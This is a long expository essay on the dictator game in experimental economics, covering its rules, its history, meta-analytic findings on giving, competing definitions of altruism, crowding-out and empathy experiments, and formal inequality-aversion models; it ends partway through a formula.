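# The Dictator Game as a Measure of Altruism

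## What is the dictator game, and how much do people give?

The dictator game is an economic experiment in which one person decides how to divide a sum of money with another person, who has no say in the result. Economists and psychologists have used it since the 1980s to study why people share. Many of them treat the amount given as a measure of altruism, which in ordinary speech means caring about someone else's welfare. Part of the game's appeal is that the rules are simple and the outcome is a single number.

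### The rules

In a typical session with $10 at stake, the experimenter randomly divides the participants between two rooms and pairs each person in the first room with someone in the second. The person in the first room, the dictator, holds the $10 (the endowment) and chooses how much of it to give the person in the second room, the recipient. A dictator who gives $3 (the transfer) keeps $7. The recipient cannot refuse the money or bargain over it, neither person learns who the other was, and they do not play again. Both usually also receive a small fee for turning up. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, called the word "game" a bit of a misnomer, since only one person makes a decision.

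The restrictions remove ordinary reasons for being generous. In daily life people give to friends who may return the favour, or to colleagues who would remember a refusal. A dictator who plays only once, with an unknown stranger, has no such reason. However, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, pointed out that every "anonymous" bargaining experiment they knew of hid the participants from each other but let the experimenter see who had chosen what.

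Researchers vary the details. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave everyone in both rooms $5 and each dictator another $5, any part of which the dictator could pass on in steps of 50 cents. In the standard version, half the participants are dictators, and they know it when they choose. Some experimenters instead ask all participants to decide as dictators, then draw lots to determine whose decisions count. Others have every participant give to one person and receive from another, so a dictator can expect some income from someone else's generosity.

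A dictator who cares only about her own money should transfer nothing. If she has an endowment of $10 and transfers *t* dollars, she keeps 10 − *t* and cannot get any of the transfer back, so she does best at *t* = 0. This prediction assumes that people are purely self-interested, which rationality alone does not require. As List notes, the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice, leave open whether a person cares about other people's income. Someone who gives $4 because she would like the stranger to have it is not making a mistake, but her preferences differ from those assumed in the simplest economic models.

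### From the ultimatum game to the dictator game

The dictator game became established in economics because it addressed a question left open by an earlier experiment, the ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share; otherwise, both get nothing.

As Güth and Kocher recount in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (2013), Werner Güth got the money for the first such experiment, 1,000 German marks, from the organisers of a workshop in September 1977. He ran it with the help of two students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze, and the three published it in 1982. Güth thinks he may have had the idea from psychologists' work earlier in the 1970s, in which people allocating a reward had tended to do so fairly. He wanted to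 know whether the fairness would survive once the other side could do something about the offer. (So the basic situation of the dictator game, one person dividing and another receiving, is older than its usual date in economics.)

In the ultimatum game, proposers on average offer around 40 to 50% of the sum, and responders turn down nearly all offers well below 20%. Standard theory instead predicts that a responder who cares only about money will accept any positive amount, and that a proposer who foresees this will offer the smallest amount possible.

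The rejections were awkward for the theory, but the generous offers were ambiguous. A proposer might offer half because half is fair, or because a lower offer might fail. Hoffman and colleagues wrote the second motive as a formula. Let *M* be the sum, *X* the offer, *u*(*M* − *X*) the value that the proposer places on the remainder, and *F*(*X*) the probability, in the proposer's own estimate, that the responder accepts *X*. The proposer then picks the offer that makes

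*u*(*M* − *X*) × *F*(*X*)

as large as possible. Suppose that the sum is $10, that the proposer values only dollars, and that he expects responders to accept $1 three times in ten, $4 nine times in ten and $5 always. An offer of $1 earns him $2.70 on average, an offer of $4 earns $5.40 and an offer of $5 earns $5.00. Of these he chooses $4, without a trace of fairness. Those acceptance rates are made up, but the real ones have much the same effect: Cooper and Kagel (2013), in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, put the most profitable offer at around 40 to 45% of the sum.

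Removing the responder's veto separates the two motives. In the formula, *F*(*X*) becomes 1 for every offer, so a selfish proposer has no reason to offer anything.

List credits Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) with the first dictator game in economics, reported in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*. They had 161 psychology students at Cornell University divide $20 with an anonymous classmate who could not reject the division. Each student could either keep $18 and give $2 or split the money evenly, and 122 (76%) chose the even split. Kahneman and colleagues considered this stronger evidence of fairness towards strangers than offers in the ultimatum game, because the dictators did not have to fear rejection.

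In a second stage, the students could share $10 evenly with someone who had split evenly, or share $12 evenly with someone who had taken the $18. Choosing the fair partner cost them a dollar. Of the students who had themselves split evenly, 88% chose the fair partner, compared with 31% of those who had not, so the students' first choices were at least consistent with their later ones.

Students in the 1986 experiment knew that the experimenters would draw eight pairs at random and pay them according to their answers, so the choice was not entirely hypothetical, although List describes it that way. But Bolton and colleagues put a student's chance of payment at only about 0.05, so a generous choice would probably cost the student nothing. Another problem is that students could give only $2 or $10, so the 76% who gave $10 must include an unknown number who would have preferred to give less,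 such as $5. The average transfer was about 40% of the $20, which was higher than in later experiments with real money and a wider choice.

In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) had some participants play the ultimatum game and others the dictator game, with a full range of divisions to choose from. They paid participants their earnings from the game in some sessions but not in others. The dictators sat in room A and the recipients in room B. Participants read in their instructions that $5 (or, in a further experiment, $10) "has been provisionally allocated to each pair" and that the person in room A could propose how much each was to receive. Everyone also got a participation fee, which Hoffman and colleagues report as $3.

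Forsythe and colleagues tested whether fairness alone makes ultimatum proposers generous, in which case removing the veto should not change their offers. With real money at stake, offers in the two games differed significantly and dictators kept more for themselves, so the researchers concluded that fairness by itself cannot explain what proposers do. Doubling the sum from $5 to $10 did not alter the result. Dictators who were paid what they kept behaved differently from those who only filled in a form, which is another reason for caution about the 1986 figure.

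In the $10 game, Bolton and colleagues report that 79% of dictators still gave something, 20% gave half, and the most common transfer was $3. Cooper and Kagel say instead that the most common offer fell from an even split in the ultimatum game to zero in the dictator game. The accounts probably differ because the first draws on the $10 games and the second on the $5 games, either alone or pooled with the $10 ones. In both accounts, fear of rejection explains a good part of what ultimatum proposers offer, but it can't explain what dictators give, because recipients can't reject the split. Cooper and Kagel take dictators' giving to suggest some concern for the well-being of others, and this giving is why researchers thought of using the game to measure altruism.

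### What hundreds of dictator games add up to

Many researchers took up the game after 1994. In 2011, Christoph Engel published a meta-analysis that statistically combined the findings of 131 papers covering 616 treatments. A treatment is one version of an experiment. In a between-subjects comparison, each participant takes part in only one treatment, so the researcher compares different groups of people. In List's between-subjects experiment, 24 dictators played the baseline game described above, and three other groups of about 48 each played altered versions of it.

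Every experimenter has to settle many details that they don't mean to study, and Engel's method uses the variation in those details across experiments. For example, one researcher might vary the sum of money and recruit students, while another varies the instructions and recruits from the general public. Neither experiment alone can compare students with other adults, but a regression on both, pooled with several hundred more, can estimate the difference while holding the other recorded features constant. Such estimates are weaker than those from a single experiment that changes one thing at a time, because studies that differ in one respect often differ in others that nobody recorded.

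FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one re-analysis of Engel's work, by Zhang and Ortmann (2014). They found Engel's work robust, with the important exception of how he coded experiments in which dictators could take money as well as give it.

Across all the treatments in Engel's collection, dictators gave on average about 28% of the endowment, somewhat more than economists had been quoting. List, relying on an earlier tabulation by the economist Colin Camerer, put the typical mean at roughly 20%, with usually more than 60% of dictators giving something. Engel included many experiments in which researchers had deliberately changed the game, so his 28% is an average over a family of related games and depends on which variants researchers found interesting. The higher figure therefore does not show that people had become more generous, and it should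 not serve as the expected result of the plain $10 version.

A bigger difficulty is that hardly any dictator gives the mean amount. In a $10 game the mean transfer would be $2.80, which nobody can give if the experimenter allows only whole dollars. Engel also reconstructed 20,813 individual choices. In 36% of them the dictator gave nothing, in 17% the dictator split the money equally, and in 5% the dictator gave everything away. In the remaining 42% the dictator chose some other amount.

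The largest single group gives nothing, as self-interest predicts, and those who split the money equally follow a simple rule of fairness. The 5% who give everything fit neither description, since they keep nothing for themselves. The average across these groups correctly summarizes how much money changed hands, but it is nearly useless as a description of any one person.

It helps to break the mean into two parts, the share of dictators who give anything and the average gift among those who do:

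mean transfer = share who give × average transfer of those who give

In Engel's distribution, 64% of dictators give something. If the overall mean of 28% holds for these choices too, the givers hand over about 44% of the endowment on average. List's smaller baseline shows the same pattern. His 24 dictators gave $32 out of a possible $120, a mean of $1.33 each, but seven gave nothing and the other 17 averaged $1.88.

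Engel used two statistical models to interpret the many gifts of zero. In a Tobit model, some of the dictators who give nothing would have liked to take money from the recipient, but the rules don't let them go below zero. Dictators who give nothing therefore differ from one another in ways the game conceals. In a hurdle model, dictators decide first whether to give and then how much, so what leads a person to give may be quite different from what determines the size of the gift.

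The choice matters whenever a change to the game moves the mean. A fall from 28% to 14% could happen because half of the givers stopped giving, or because all of them gave half as much.

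## When would giving count as altruism?

Nearly two thirds of the dictators in Engel's collection gave something away. Whether that makes them altruists depends first on the definition of altruism, and researchers who use the game define it in at least three ways.

The least demanding meaning of altruism considers only behaviour. *Experimentally Induced Empathy does not Affect Monetarily Incentivized Dictator Game Behavior* (Lönnqvist and Walkowitz, 2018) quotes the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, who define altruism as "costly acts that confer economic benefits on other individuals". A dictator who gives $3 has acted altruistically in this sense, whatever her reasons, so the game measures altruism almost by definition. *The influence of role awareness, empathy induction and trait empathy* (Herne, Hietanen and colleagues, 2022) adopts this kind of definition and adds that the game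 does not reveal dictators' motivations.

Economists who write down utility functions usually define altruism as a preference. Someone has an altruistic preference if, with her own payoff held fixed, she prefers outcomes in which another person gets more. This goes further than the behavioural definition because the same preference should also apply to her other choices, including those she makes when the experimenter changes the amounts that people start with. The definition leaves open why she prefers those outcomes.

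Psychologists have mostly wanted to know why people give. Daniel Batson, who has run experiments on helping for decades, defines altruism as a motive whose final aim is another person's welfare. Suppose a dictator gives only to relieve her discomfort at the thought of a stranger going home empty-handed, and forgetting about the stranger would have worked just as well. Psychologists in this tradition call her motive egoistic. But she could make exactly the same choices as someone who is concerned for the stranger, and an economist could describe both people with the same utility function.

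In *Altruism in Experiments*, the economists Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2007) also define altruism as a motive. They borrow from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, for whom altruism is a willingness to act out of regard for what is good for others, without needing a selfish reason. His definition doesn't require sacrifice, and it allows ulterior motives as long as they are not the only ones.

Researchers who call the dictator game a measure of altruism often don't say which of these they mean. Jiménez-Buedo (2026), in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, quotes Hilbig and colleagues, who call the game "commonly considered the most straightforward measure of altruistic behaviour". She also quotes Camerer and Fehr (2003), who write in *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences using Experimental Games* that such games "can be used to measure social preferences". Social preferences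 include any concern with other people's payoffs, even a dislike of being worse off than others. The claim that needs testing is that the size of a dictator's transfer shows how much she values the recipient's welfare. This is more specific than Camerer and Fehr's claim and goes further than a claim about behaviour.

### From a transfer to a motive

The argument for that reading has four steps.

1. The recipient can neither repay a gift nor punish a refusal.
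2. So giving brings the dictator no material return.
3. So a dictator who gives must value something about giving more than she values the money.
4. So she values the recipient's welfare.

The rules of the game guarantee step 1. Step 2 also assumes that nobody else rewards generosity, which could be false if, say, the experimenter marks the dictator's coursework. Step 3 assumes that she understood the rules and gave on purpose. Confusion is a serious worry in public goods games, in which several people decide how much to pay into a common fund. A selfish player who understands the game pays in nothing, so any mistake looks like generosity. Andreoni and colleagues cite an estimate that only about half of the contributions come from people who understand that keeping the money pays better. Confusion matters less in the plain dictator game because it is hard to misunderstand.

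Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because "something about giving" could mean several things. The dictator may enjoy the act of giving, which economists call warm glow. She may dislike having $10 more than someone who did nothing to deserve less (inequality aversion). She may believe that people ought to share a windfall, and follow that rule without any particular feeling about the recipient. Or she may want the experimenter, or herself, to think well of her. Any of these motives could lead her to give $3, and she could have all of them without caring about the recipient's well-being.

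Andreoni and colleagues accept that experimenters never observe altruism directly and can only rule out ulterior motives one by one, treating what is left as altruism. They think the evidence favours altruism, since repeated attempts have not explained away all the giving. This is a reasonable argument that some altruism exists, but it helps much less with measurement, because a researcher who wants to read a $3 gift as an amount of altruism has to know how much of the $3 each of those other motives accounts for.

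Warm glow and altruism may also be hard to distinguish, even in principle. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that the two are complements, so that the more someone wants to act unselfishly, the more satisfaction she gets from doing so. If they are right, a dictator's pleasure in giving is no evidence against her caring about the recipient, and may even result from that caring.

### Pure altruism, warm glow and crowding out

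The distinction between altruism and warm glow came into economics through a question about charity and taxes. In the standard model, which goes back to Gary Becker in the 1970s, donors care only about what a charity achieves. If the government taxes each donor a dollar and gives it to the charity, each donor gives a dollar less, which leaves the charity with the same total as before. *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis* (Bolton and Katok, 1998) reports estimates from field studies in which private giving fell by only 5 to 28% of the government's contribution. James Andreoni therefore proposed, in 1989 and 1990, that donors also get something from the act of giving.

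Crumpler and Grossman, in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, set out his utility functions for gifts to a charity. Adapted to a dictator game, with *x* for the money the dictator ends up with, *y* for the money the recipient ends up with and *t* for the transfer, they are:

- pure altruism: *U* = *u*(*x*, *y*)
- warm glow alone: *U* = *u*(*x*, *t*)
- both together, which Andreoni called impure altruism: *U* = *u*(*x*, *y*, *t*)

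In the standard game the recipient starts with nothing, so *y* and *t* are equal. No transfer in that game, however large, can distinguish the three functions. To distinguish them, the experimenter has to give the recipient some money at the start.

A dictator who starts with $10 and gives $3 to a recipient with nothing turns a 10/0 split into 7/3. If the same two people start at 8/2 instead, and she cares only about who ends up with what, she should give $1. She can still reach 7/3, and she already preferred it to every other division now open to her. The $2 the recipient gets from the experimenter then replaces $2 of her own giving, which economists call complete crowding out.

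A dictator who gives only for the warm glow ignores the $2 the recipient already has, because she didn't give it. She might give $3 again and end at 5/5. But she now has less to give from, and if she habitually gives 30% of whatever she holds, she gives $2.40 of her $8. The $2 has then crowded out 60 cents of her giving, or 30% of its amount. Partial crowding out therefore doesn't prove that a dictator cares about the recipient at all.

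Testing for complete crowding out can separate people who care about outcomes from people who care about the act of giving, but it can't separate altruism from a taste for fairness. A dictator who wants an equal division also shows complete crowding out, because she gives $5 from 10/0 and $3 from 8/2, leaving both players with $5 each time. More generally, anyone who cares about the gap between the two final amounts has a utility function of the form *u*(*x*, *y*), which is the form labelled "pure altruism".

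To distinguish altruism from inequality aversion, we could ask whether a dictator would like a recipient who already has more than she does to receive another dollar at no cost to her. An altruist would, but someone who only dislikes inequality would not. *Motives for Giving*, by Ashley, Ball and Eckel, reanalysed two classic public goods experiments and found support for inequality aversion but little for altruism or warm glow. This is some reason to take inequality aversion seriously as an explanation for dictators' giving, although players in public goods games respond to one another, which dictators cannot do.

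### What the crowding-out experiments found

Bolton and Katok ran the test at Penn State University with $20 for each pair of students. In some pairs, the dictator started with $18 and the recipient with $2. In others, they started with $15 and $5. If dictators care only about outcomes, the recipient's extra $3 should make them give $3 less, or nothing if they would have given less than $3. The extra $3 crowded out 73.7% of giving, and Bolton and Katok concluded that dictators care partly about the act of giving.

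The statistical evidence for the conclusion is weak. With 42 dictators in the 18/2 treatment and 46 in the 15/5 treatment, Bolton and Katok could not reject complete crowding out (p = 0.11). They could reject it only after adding 27 dictators from a second version of the 15/5 treatment, and even then only with a one-tailed test (p = 0.045).

In both treatments, transfers clustered at zero and at the amount that left each person with $10. That amount was $8 from 18/2 and $5 from 15/5, as complete crowding out requires. Among the dictators who gave, these equal splitters fitted the "pure altruism" function best, and the departures from it came from everyone else. But the equal splitters' choices look more like following a rule about fair shares than concern for a particular stranger.

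Bolton and Katok also compared their 15/5 results with those of an earlier experiment they had run with effectively the same starting amounts. The earlier instructions described a "game" between Player A and Player B, while the new ones described a "distribution task". Dictators gave considerably more in the new experiment. Someone who cares only about the final amounts has no reason to give more because the wording changed.

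In *Mixed Feelings*, Konow made a similar comparison, in which recipients began with either nothing or $4. Crumpler and Grossman report that he too found incomplete crowding out. Konow himself concludes that warm glow cannot be the only motive for giving.

*An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis* (Eckel, Grossman and Johnston, 2005) replaced the student recipient with a charity that the dictator picked from a list. It kept the 18/2 and 15/5 starting amounts. Some dictators were told only what they and the charity had to begin with, while others read that they had started with $20 and that a tax had moved $2 or $5 of it to the charity. The possible payoffs were the same under both descriptions, but according to Crumpler and Grossman, there was no crowding out when the tax was hidden and complete crowding out when it was explicit.

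The result with the hidden tax is hard to reconcile with donors caring only about outcomes. Eckel and colleagues take the two results together as evidence for warm glow. On their account, a donor who knows that the tax came out of her $20 gets the satisfaction of having given it, so she gives less on top. But Bolton and Katok understood warm glow differently, and explained their own result by saying that a forced transfer does not give the satisfaction of a voluntary one. If that is so, announcing the tax should have made no difference. Perhaps donors who knew about the tax felt that they had already done their share, which would be closer to following a norm than to enjoying giving.

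In an experiment published in 2008, Crumpler and Grossman gave each participant $10 and promised another $10 to a charity of her choice. (Both amounts were $15 in the last of the six sessions.) She could pass any part of her money to the charity, but the experimenters reduced their contribution by a dollar for every dollar she passed. The charity would receive the same total whatever she did, so a participant who cared only about its income would keep everything.

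Crumpler and Grossman restricted their main analysis to the 102 people who could say afterwards how much the charity would get, and 57% of these still gave something. The average gift was about 20% of the endowment, compared with 30 to 49% in similar experiments where gifts did add to the charity's income. The share of givers fell from 77% in the early sessions to 51% in the later ones, where most participants worked through a short quiz on the rules before deciding. This suggests that some of the early giving came from confusion.

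They interpret the remainder as warm glow, which they take to be a large part of charitable giving in the laboratory. They also mention a complication that I think deserves more weight than they give it.

Each dollar passed to the charity saved the experimenters a dollar, so the gift did change an outcome by leaving the experimenters better off. A participant who felt kindly towards them, or who thought they wanted her to give, would have behaved in the same way as one who enjoyed giving.

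By this point, experiments with fairly similar designs had put crowding out anywhere from zero to 100%. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) argued in *Why Do People Give?* that researchers can't tell from a single measurement of crowding out what motivates donors. If crowding out is 80% when others have given $10, the donor could put four times as much weight on the recipient's total as on her own gift, weight the two equally, or even care only about her own gift.

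One proposed test was to measure crowding out twice, once when the recipient has little and once when the recipient has a lot. When a child has only $4 coming for books, another dollar helps a lot, and concern for the child can dominate. When the child has $28 coming, another dollar helps less, but the pleasure of giving it is the same. A donor with both motives should therefore show less crowding out at the higher amount. Andreoni had built his model to explain incomplete crowding out, so finding more cases of incomplete crowding out was a weak test of his model, and nobody had yet checked whether crowding out declines as the recipient gets more.

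The experiment paired each of 85 University of Pittsburgh students with a different child whose home had extensive fire damage. A foundation gave a fixed sum towards books for the child, the student could add to it, and the American Red Cross delivered the books. No one else was buying books for these children, so the student alone decided the total. Each student made six decisions with different starting amounts, and one of the six was carried out.

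At the low level, the researchers compared a foundation gift of $4 and an endowment of $46 with a gift of $10 and an endowment of $40. Crowding out was 97%, not significantly different from complete. At the high level, they raised the gift from $28 to $34 and again cut the endowment from $46 to $40. Crowding out was 82%, which was significantly different from complete (p = 0.034). An experimenter who had tested only the low amounts would have concluded that people are pure altruists. The evidence that crowding out declined between the two levels is weaker (p = 0.07).

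Another comparison in the same data tests more directly whether donors care about the recipient. The researchers held the student's endowment at $40 and raised only the foundation's gift. Someone who gives purely for the warm glow has no reason to change her gift, since her own money is unchanged. Students cut their gifts by about 64 cents for each extra dollar from the foundation when its gift was low, and by less when it was high. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues rejected warm glow as the sole motive at both levels (p < 0.001).

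To estimate how much each motive mattered, they fitted a particular utility function to the choices:

*U* = (1 − *α* − *β*) ln *x* + *α* ln *y* + *β* ln *t*

Here *y* is the total spent on the child's books, *α* is the weight on that total and *β* is the weight on the student's own gift. Because of the logarithms, each further dollar counts for less. The estimates were 0.594 for *α* and 0.021 for *β*, so warm glow made up about 3% of the combined weight. The researchers also fitted the function to each student separately, and classed 37 as pure altruists, 33 as having both motives and 8 as giving only for the warm glow. They could not classify the other 7, most of whom gave everything or nothing every time.

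This is the best evidence from the crowding-out experiments that some donors care about what the recipient ends up with. It doesn't show that they care in Batson's sense, because a student who thinks that every child ought to have a decent set of books would make the same choices. A child who has just lost a home is also a very different recipient from an anonymous student in the next room, so we can't apply the 3% to the standard game.

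### Does more empathy mean more giving?

Crowding-out experiments infer what people value by comparing transfers. A researcher can also try to strengthen an altruistic motive and see whether transfers rise. Batson's empathy–altruism hypothesis suggests a way to do this, since it holds that feeling empathy for someone produces a motive to increase that person's welfare. If transfers measure that motive, dictators who feel more empathy for the recipient should give more.

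Lönnqvist and Walkowitz tested whether empathy increases giving, using 476 dictators at a German university. Each had €10 and could either keep €8 and give €2 or split the money equally. Before choosing, about half of them spent five minutes writing three sentences on how the recipient might feel and how the decision would affect them. The others wrote about the previous day's weather. The exercise raised empathy from an average of 1.5 to 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. But 37% of the empathy group chose the equal split, compared with 31% of the weather group. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147).

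The experiment had a more than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the size usual in social psychology, although it doesn't rule out a small one. Lönnqvist and Walkowitz conclude that empathy produced no altruistic motive, or at most a weak one. But the exercise left most dictators with fairly mild feelings towards the recipient, which could explain the result. Or it may have created a real motive to help that the choice between €2 and €5 was too coarse to detect.

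An earlier study by Batson and Tecia Moran found that empathy increased cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by being selfish, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they are both selfish. The study had only 60 participants, playing for lottery tickets worth about 50 cents on average. Lönnqvist and Walkowitz suggest that empathy may make people generous when it costs them almost nothing, but not when a few euros are at stake.

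Herne and colleagues used a similar writing task in Finland, with €16 to divide and 131 dictators. Those who had imagined the recipient's feelings gave €7.21 on average and the rest gave €6.19, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058). Most of the difference came from sessions in which participants chose before they knew whether they would be dictators or recipients. Among those who knew they were dictators, as in the standard game, the averages were €5.59 and €5.36. The experiment had only a 20% chance of detecting a small effect, so it can't establish whether one exists. Herne and colleagues also note that the task may have led some dictators to give less, because it let them explain to the experimenter why they were keeping the money.

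Stronger methods of arousing compassion have not produced a clearer answer. In their review of earlier work, Herne and colleagues describe two experiments in which images or videos meant to arouse compassion increased giving only in subgroups, such as less religious participants. In a third, Klimecki and colleagues found that participants gave much more after watching videos of people suffering. The recipients were the people in the videos, and Herne and colleagues suspect that the extra giving may reflect a norm of helping those who suffer rather than empathy.

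## How do economic models use dictator-game giving?

Economists use dictator-game transfers in two ways, although researchers can't yet say how much of a typical transfer comes from concern for the recipient. Some treat each transfer as a choice that reveals a preference, and look for a utility function that would lead someone to make it. Others use the dictator game as a control. They subtract what people give in it from what people hand over in a more complicated game, and attribute the difference to whatever the more complicated game adds.

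### The Fehr–Schmidt model

By the late 1990s, economists knew that people often share in bargaining experiments but behave selfishly in experimental markets. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), tried to explain both facts by assuming that some people dislike inequality. Let *x* be a person's own money and *y* the other person's. Her utility is then

*U* = *x* − *α* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

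The expression max(*y* − *x*, 0) is how far behind she is, or zero if she isn't. *α* is the utility she loses for each dollar she is behind, and *β* is the utility she loses for each dollar she is ahead. (They are unrelated to the *α* and *β* that Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimated for donors.) Fehr and Schmidt assume that *β* is at least zero, less than one and no larger than *α*. With a *β* of 1, she would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead, which they find implausible.

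Suppose that she is a dictator with $10. If she gives *t* dollars, up to $5, she keeps 10 − *t* and leads by 10 − 2*t*, so

*U* = (10 − *t*) − *β*(10 − 2*t*) = 10(1 − *β*) + (2*β* − 1)*t*

Each dollar she gives costs her a dollar but narrows the gap by two, which is worth 2*β* to her. If *β* is below one half, giving makes her worse off, so she gives nothing. If *β* is above one half, each dollar she gives makes her better off until the gap closes at $5. She stops there because giving more would cost her money and also put her behind.

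With *β* = 0.4, gifts of $0, $3 and $5 give her utilities of 6, 5.4 and 5. With *β* = 0.6, the utilities are 4, 4.6 and 5. A gift of $3 is never the best choice. (At exactly one half, she is indifferent between all gifts from $0 to $5.)

Dictators in experiments often give more than nothing but less than half. Fehr and Schmidt count about 60% who did so in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, and accept that the data clearly refute the prediction.

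Even if the prediction had been right, the game would have revealed little about anyone's inequality aversion. The dictator's *α* doesn't matter as long as she stays ahead, and her transfer would show only whether her *β* is above or below one half. Dictators with *β* values of 0.05 and 0.45 would both give nothing.

Cooper and Kagel attribute a different objection, about the equal splits, to the economist Julio Rotemberg. In the model, a dictator splits the money equally because she would rather give a dollar to a poorer stranger than keep it. Rotemberg considers this an implausible amount of altruism.

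### Why curved utility doesn't solve the problem

Fehr and Schmidt suggested a repair, which is to let the dislike of being ahead grow faster than the gap. For example, suppose that the dictator loses one sixteenth of the square of her lead:

*U* = (10 − *t*) − (10 − 2*t*)² / 16

Now a gift of $3 gives her a utility of 6, compared with 5.75 for $2 or $4 and 5 for an equal split, so she gives $3. But no dictator with a utility function of this shape splits the money equally. When she is only $2 ahead, the remaining inequality lowers her utility by just 0.25, so she won't give another dollar to remove it. She would give $5 only if even the last small bit of inequality lowered her utility at a rate of at least 0.5 per dollar of inequality, which brings back Rotemberg's objection.

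The other well-known model of inequality aversion (Bolton and Ockenfels, 2000) has the same difficulty. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) describes it as a model in which a person cares about her own money and her share of the total. For any given amount of her own money, she is happiest when her share equals the average, which is one half with two people. Near one half, a small change in her share barely affects her utility, but an extra dollar still raises it. As a dictator, she therefore always keeps more than half, whereas many real dictators split the money equally.

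Cooper and Kagel think these dictators are probably following a social norm to appear fair, as Andreoni and Bernheim have argued. If so, no utility function over final payoffs will describe them well.

Another critic, Avner Shaked, complained that the Fehr–Schmidt model can fit almost any result, because a researcher can assume any mixture of *α*s and *β*s in the population. Cooper and Kagel reply that holding such models to their exact predictions is too strict. Both models brought order to results from many different games with only a small change to standard theory. That is a fair defence of a model as a summary of evidence, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to measure a preference, because inferring *β* from a transfer relies on the model's exact predictions.

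### Caring about the total

Both models also assume that nobody wants a richer person to have more. But some people will accept a wider gap if it increases the total, and Charness and Rabin (2002) proposed a model that allows for this. In a two-person version without reciprocity, a person's utility is

- *U* = (1 − *v*)*x* + *vy* when she has more than the other person
- *U* = (1 − *w*)*x* + *wy* when she has less

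The weights *v* and *w* can be positive or negative. Setting *v* = *β* and *w* = −*α* gives the Fehr–Schmidt function, so inequality aversion means that she values the other person's money when she is ahead and resents it when she is behind. If both weights are positive, she has what Charness and Rabin call social-welfare preferences.

Capraro and colleagues tested the alternatives with a series of dictator games. They report that self-interest accounted for 68% of the choices, inequality aversion for 75% and social-welfare preferences for 97%. But social-welfare preferences rule out few choices. Someone who puts positive weight on both payoffs could reasonably choose either option when one is better for her and the other is better for the recipient. The main thing she would never do is harm the recipient without gaining anything herself. So the 97% shows that people rarely do this, but it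 is little evidence of how much weight they put on the recipient's payoff.

In the plain $10 game, this model has the same straight-line form as Fehr and Schmidt's and still can't explain a gift of $3. But it allows for the few dictators who give everything away, if both their weights are above one half.

Economists continue to add terms to their models. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, combine Fehr and Schmidt's two parameters with a third, the weight a person gives to what would happen if the other player acted as she does. Using estimates from an earlier data set, they predict how different types of people would behave as dictators and in the ultimatum game. In their version with three types, two types reject some positive ultimatum offers, but one of these gives nothing as a dictator and the other gives a substantial share. If they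 are right, a person's transfer poorly predicts whether she would pay to punish an unequal offer, as one would expect if dictator giving does not reveal Fehr and Schmidt's *α*.

### Changing the price of giving

All these models have more than one parameter, so a single transfer is not enough to estimate them. To learn more about each dictator, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had each of 176 economics students make at least eight decisions in *Giving According to GARP*. In each one, the student divided tokens between herself and an anonymous other student. A token might be worth one point to her and two to the recipient, or three to her and one to the recipient. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters carried out one of her decisions, drawn at random.

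The price of giving is the amount the dictator loses for each dollar the recipient gains. In the standard dictator game it is always a dollar. If tokens are worth twice as much to the recipient as to the dictator, the price is 50 cents. At a price of a dollar, students gave away 23% on average, almost the same as in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues.

Andreoni and Miller first asked whether people's choices were consistent with each other. Suppose a student has 60 tokens, each worth one point to her and two to the recipient. She passes 10. At 10 cents a point, she earns $5 and the recipient gets $2. She then has another 60 tokens, each worth two points to her and one to the recipient, and passes 50. This time, she earns $2 and the recipient gets $5.

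These choices contradict each other. In the first decision, she kept $5 and gave the recipient $2, although she could have kept $2 and given $8. She therefore preferred keeping $5 and giving $2 to keeping $2 and giving only $5. In the second decision, she kept $2 and gave $5, although she could have kept $5 and given $3.50. That implies the opposite preference, since she turned down keeping $5 even when the recipient would have received more than $2. No utility function that increases with both people's money can produce both choices.

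The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that appear only over a chain of choices. If a person chose A when she could have had B, chose B when she could have had C, and so on down to Z, GARP requires that she not choose Z when A would have cost less. Someone's choices are consistent with some well-behaved utility function if and only if they satisfy GARP.

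Of the 176 students, 18 broke GARP or a related axiom, and most would have passed with a tiny change to one choice. Only three had serious violations. The test was fairly demanding, since 78% of simulated people who chose at random failed when they made eight decisions, and 95% failed when they made eleven. Andreoni and Miller conclude that altruism is rational, in the sense that economists can describe it with an ordinary utility function.

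However, a student who always keeps everything also passes the test, and so does one who always equalises the payoffs because she thinks people should. The test shows that most people respond to prices in an orderly way, but not why they do.

### Selfish, equalising and efficient dictators

Three simple utility functions exactly fitted the choices of 43% of the students. Forty of these students were perfectly selfish. Another 25 always gave both people the same payoff, as if only the smaller of the two payoffs counted. Eleven gave the tokens to whoever got more for them, as if only the total counted. Andreoni and Miller then assigned each of the other students to the nearest of these three types. This put 47% of all the students in the selfish group, 30% in the equalising group and 22% in the group that maximised the total.

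To describe the students who fitted only approximately, they used a function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

*U* = [*a* *x*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) *y*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

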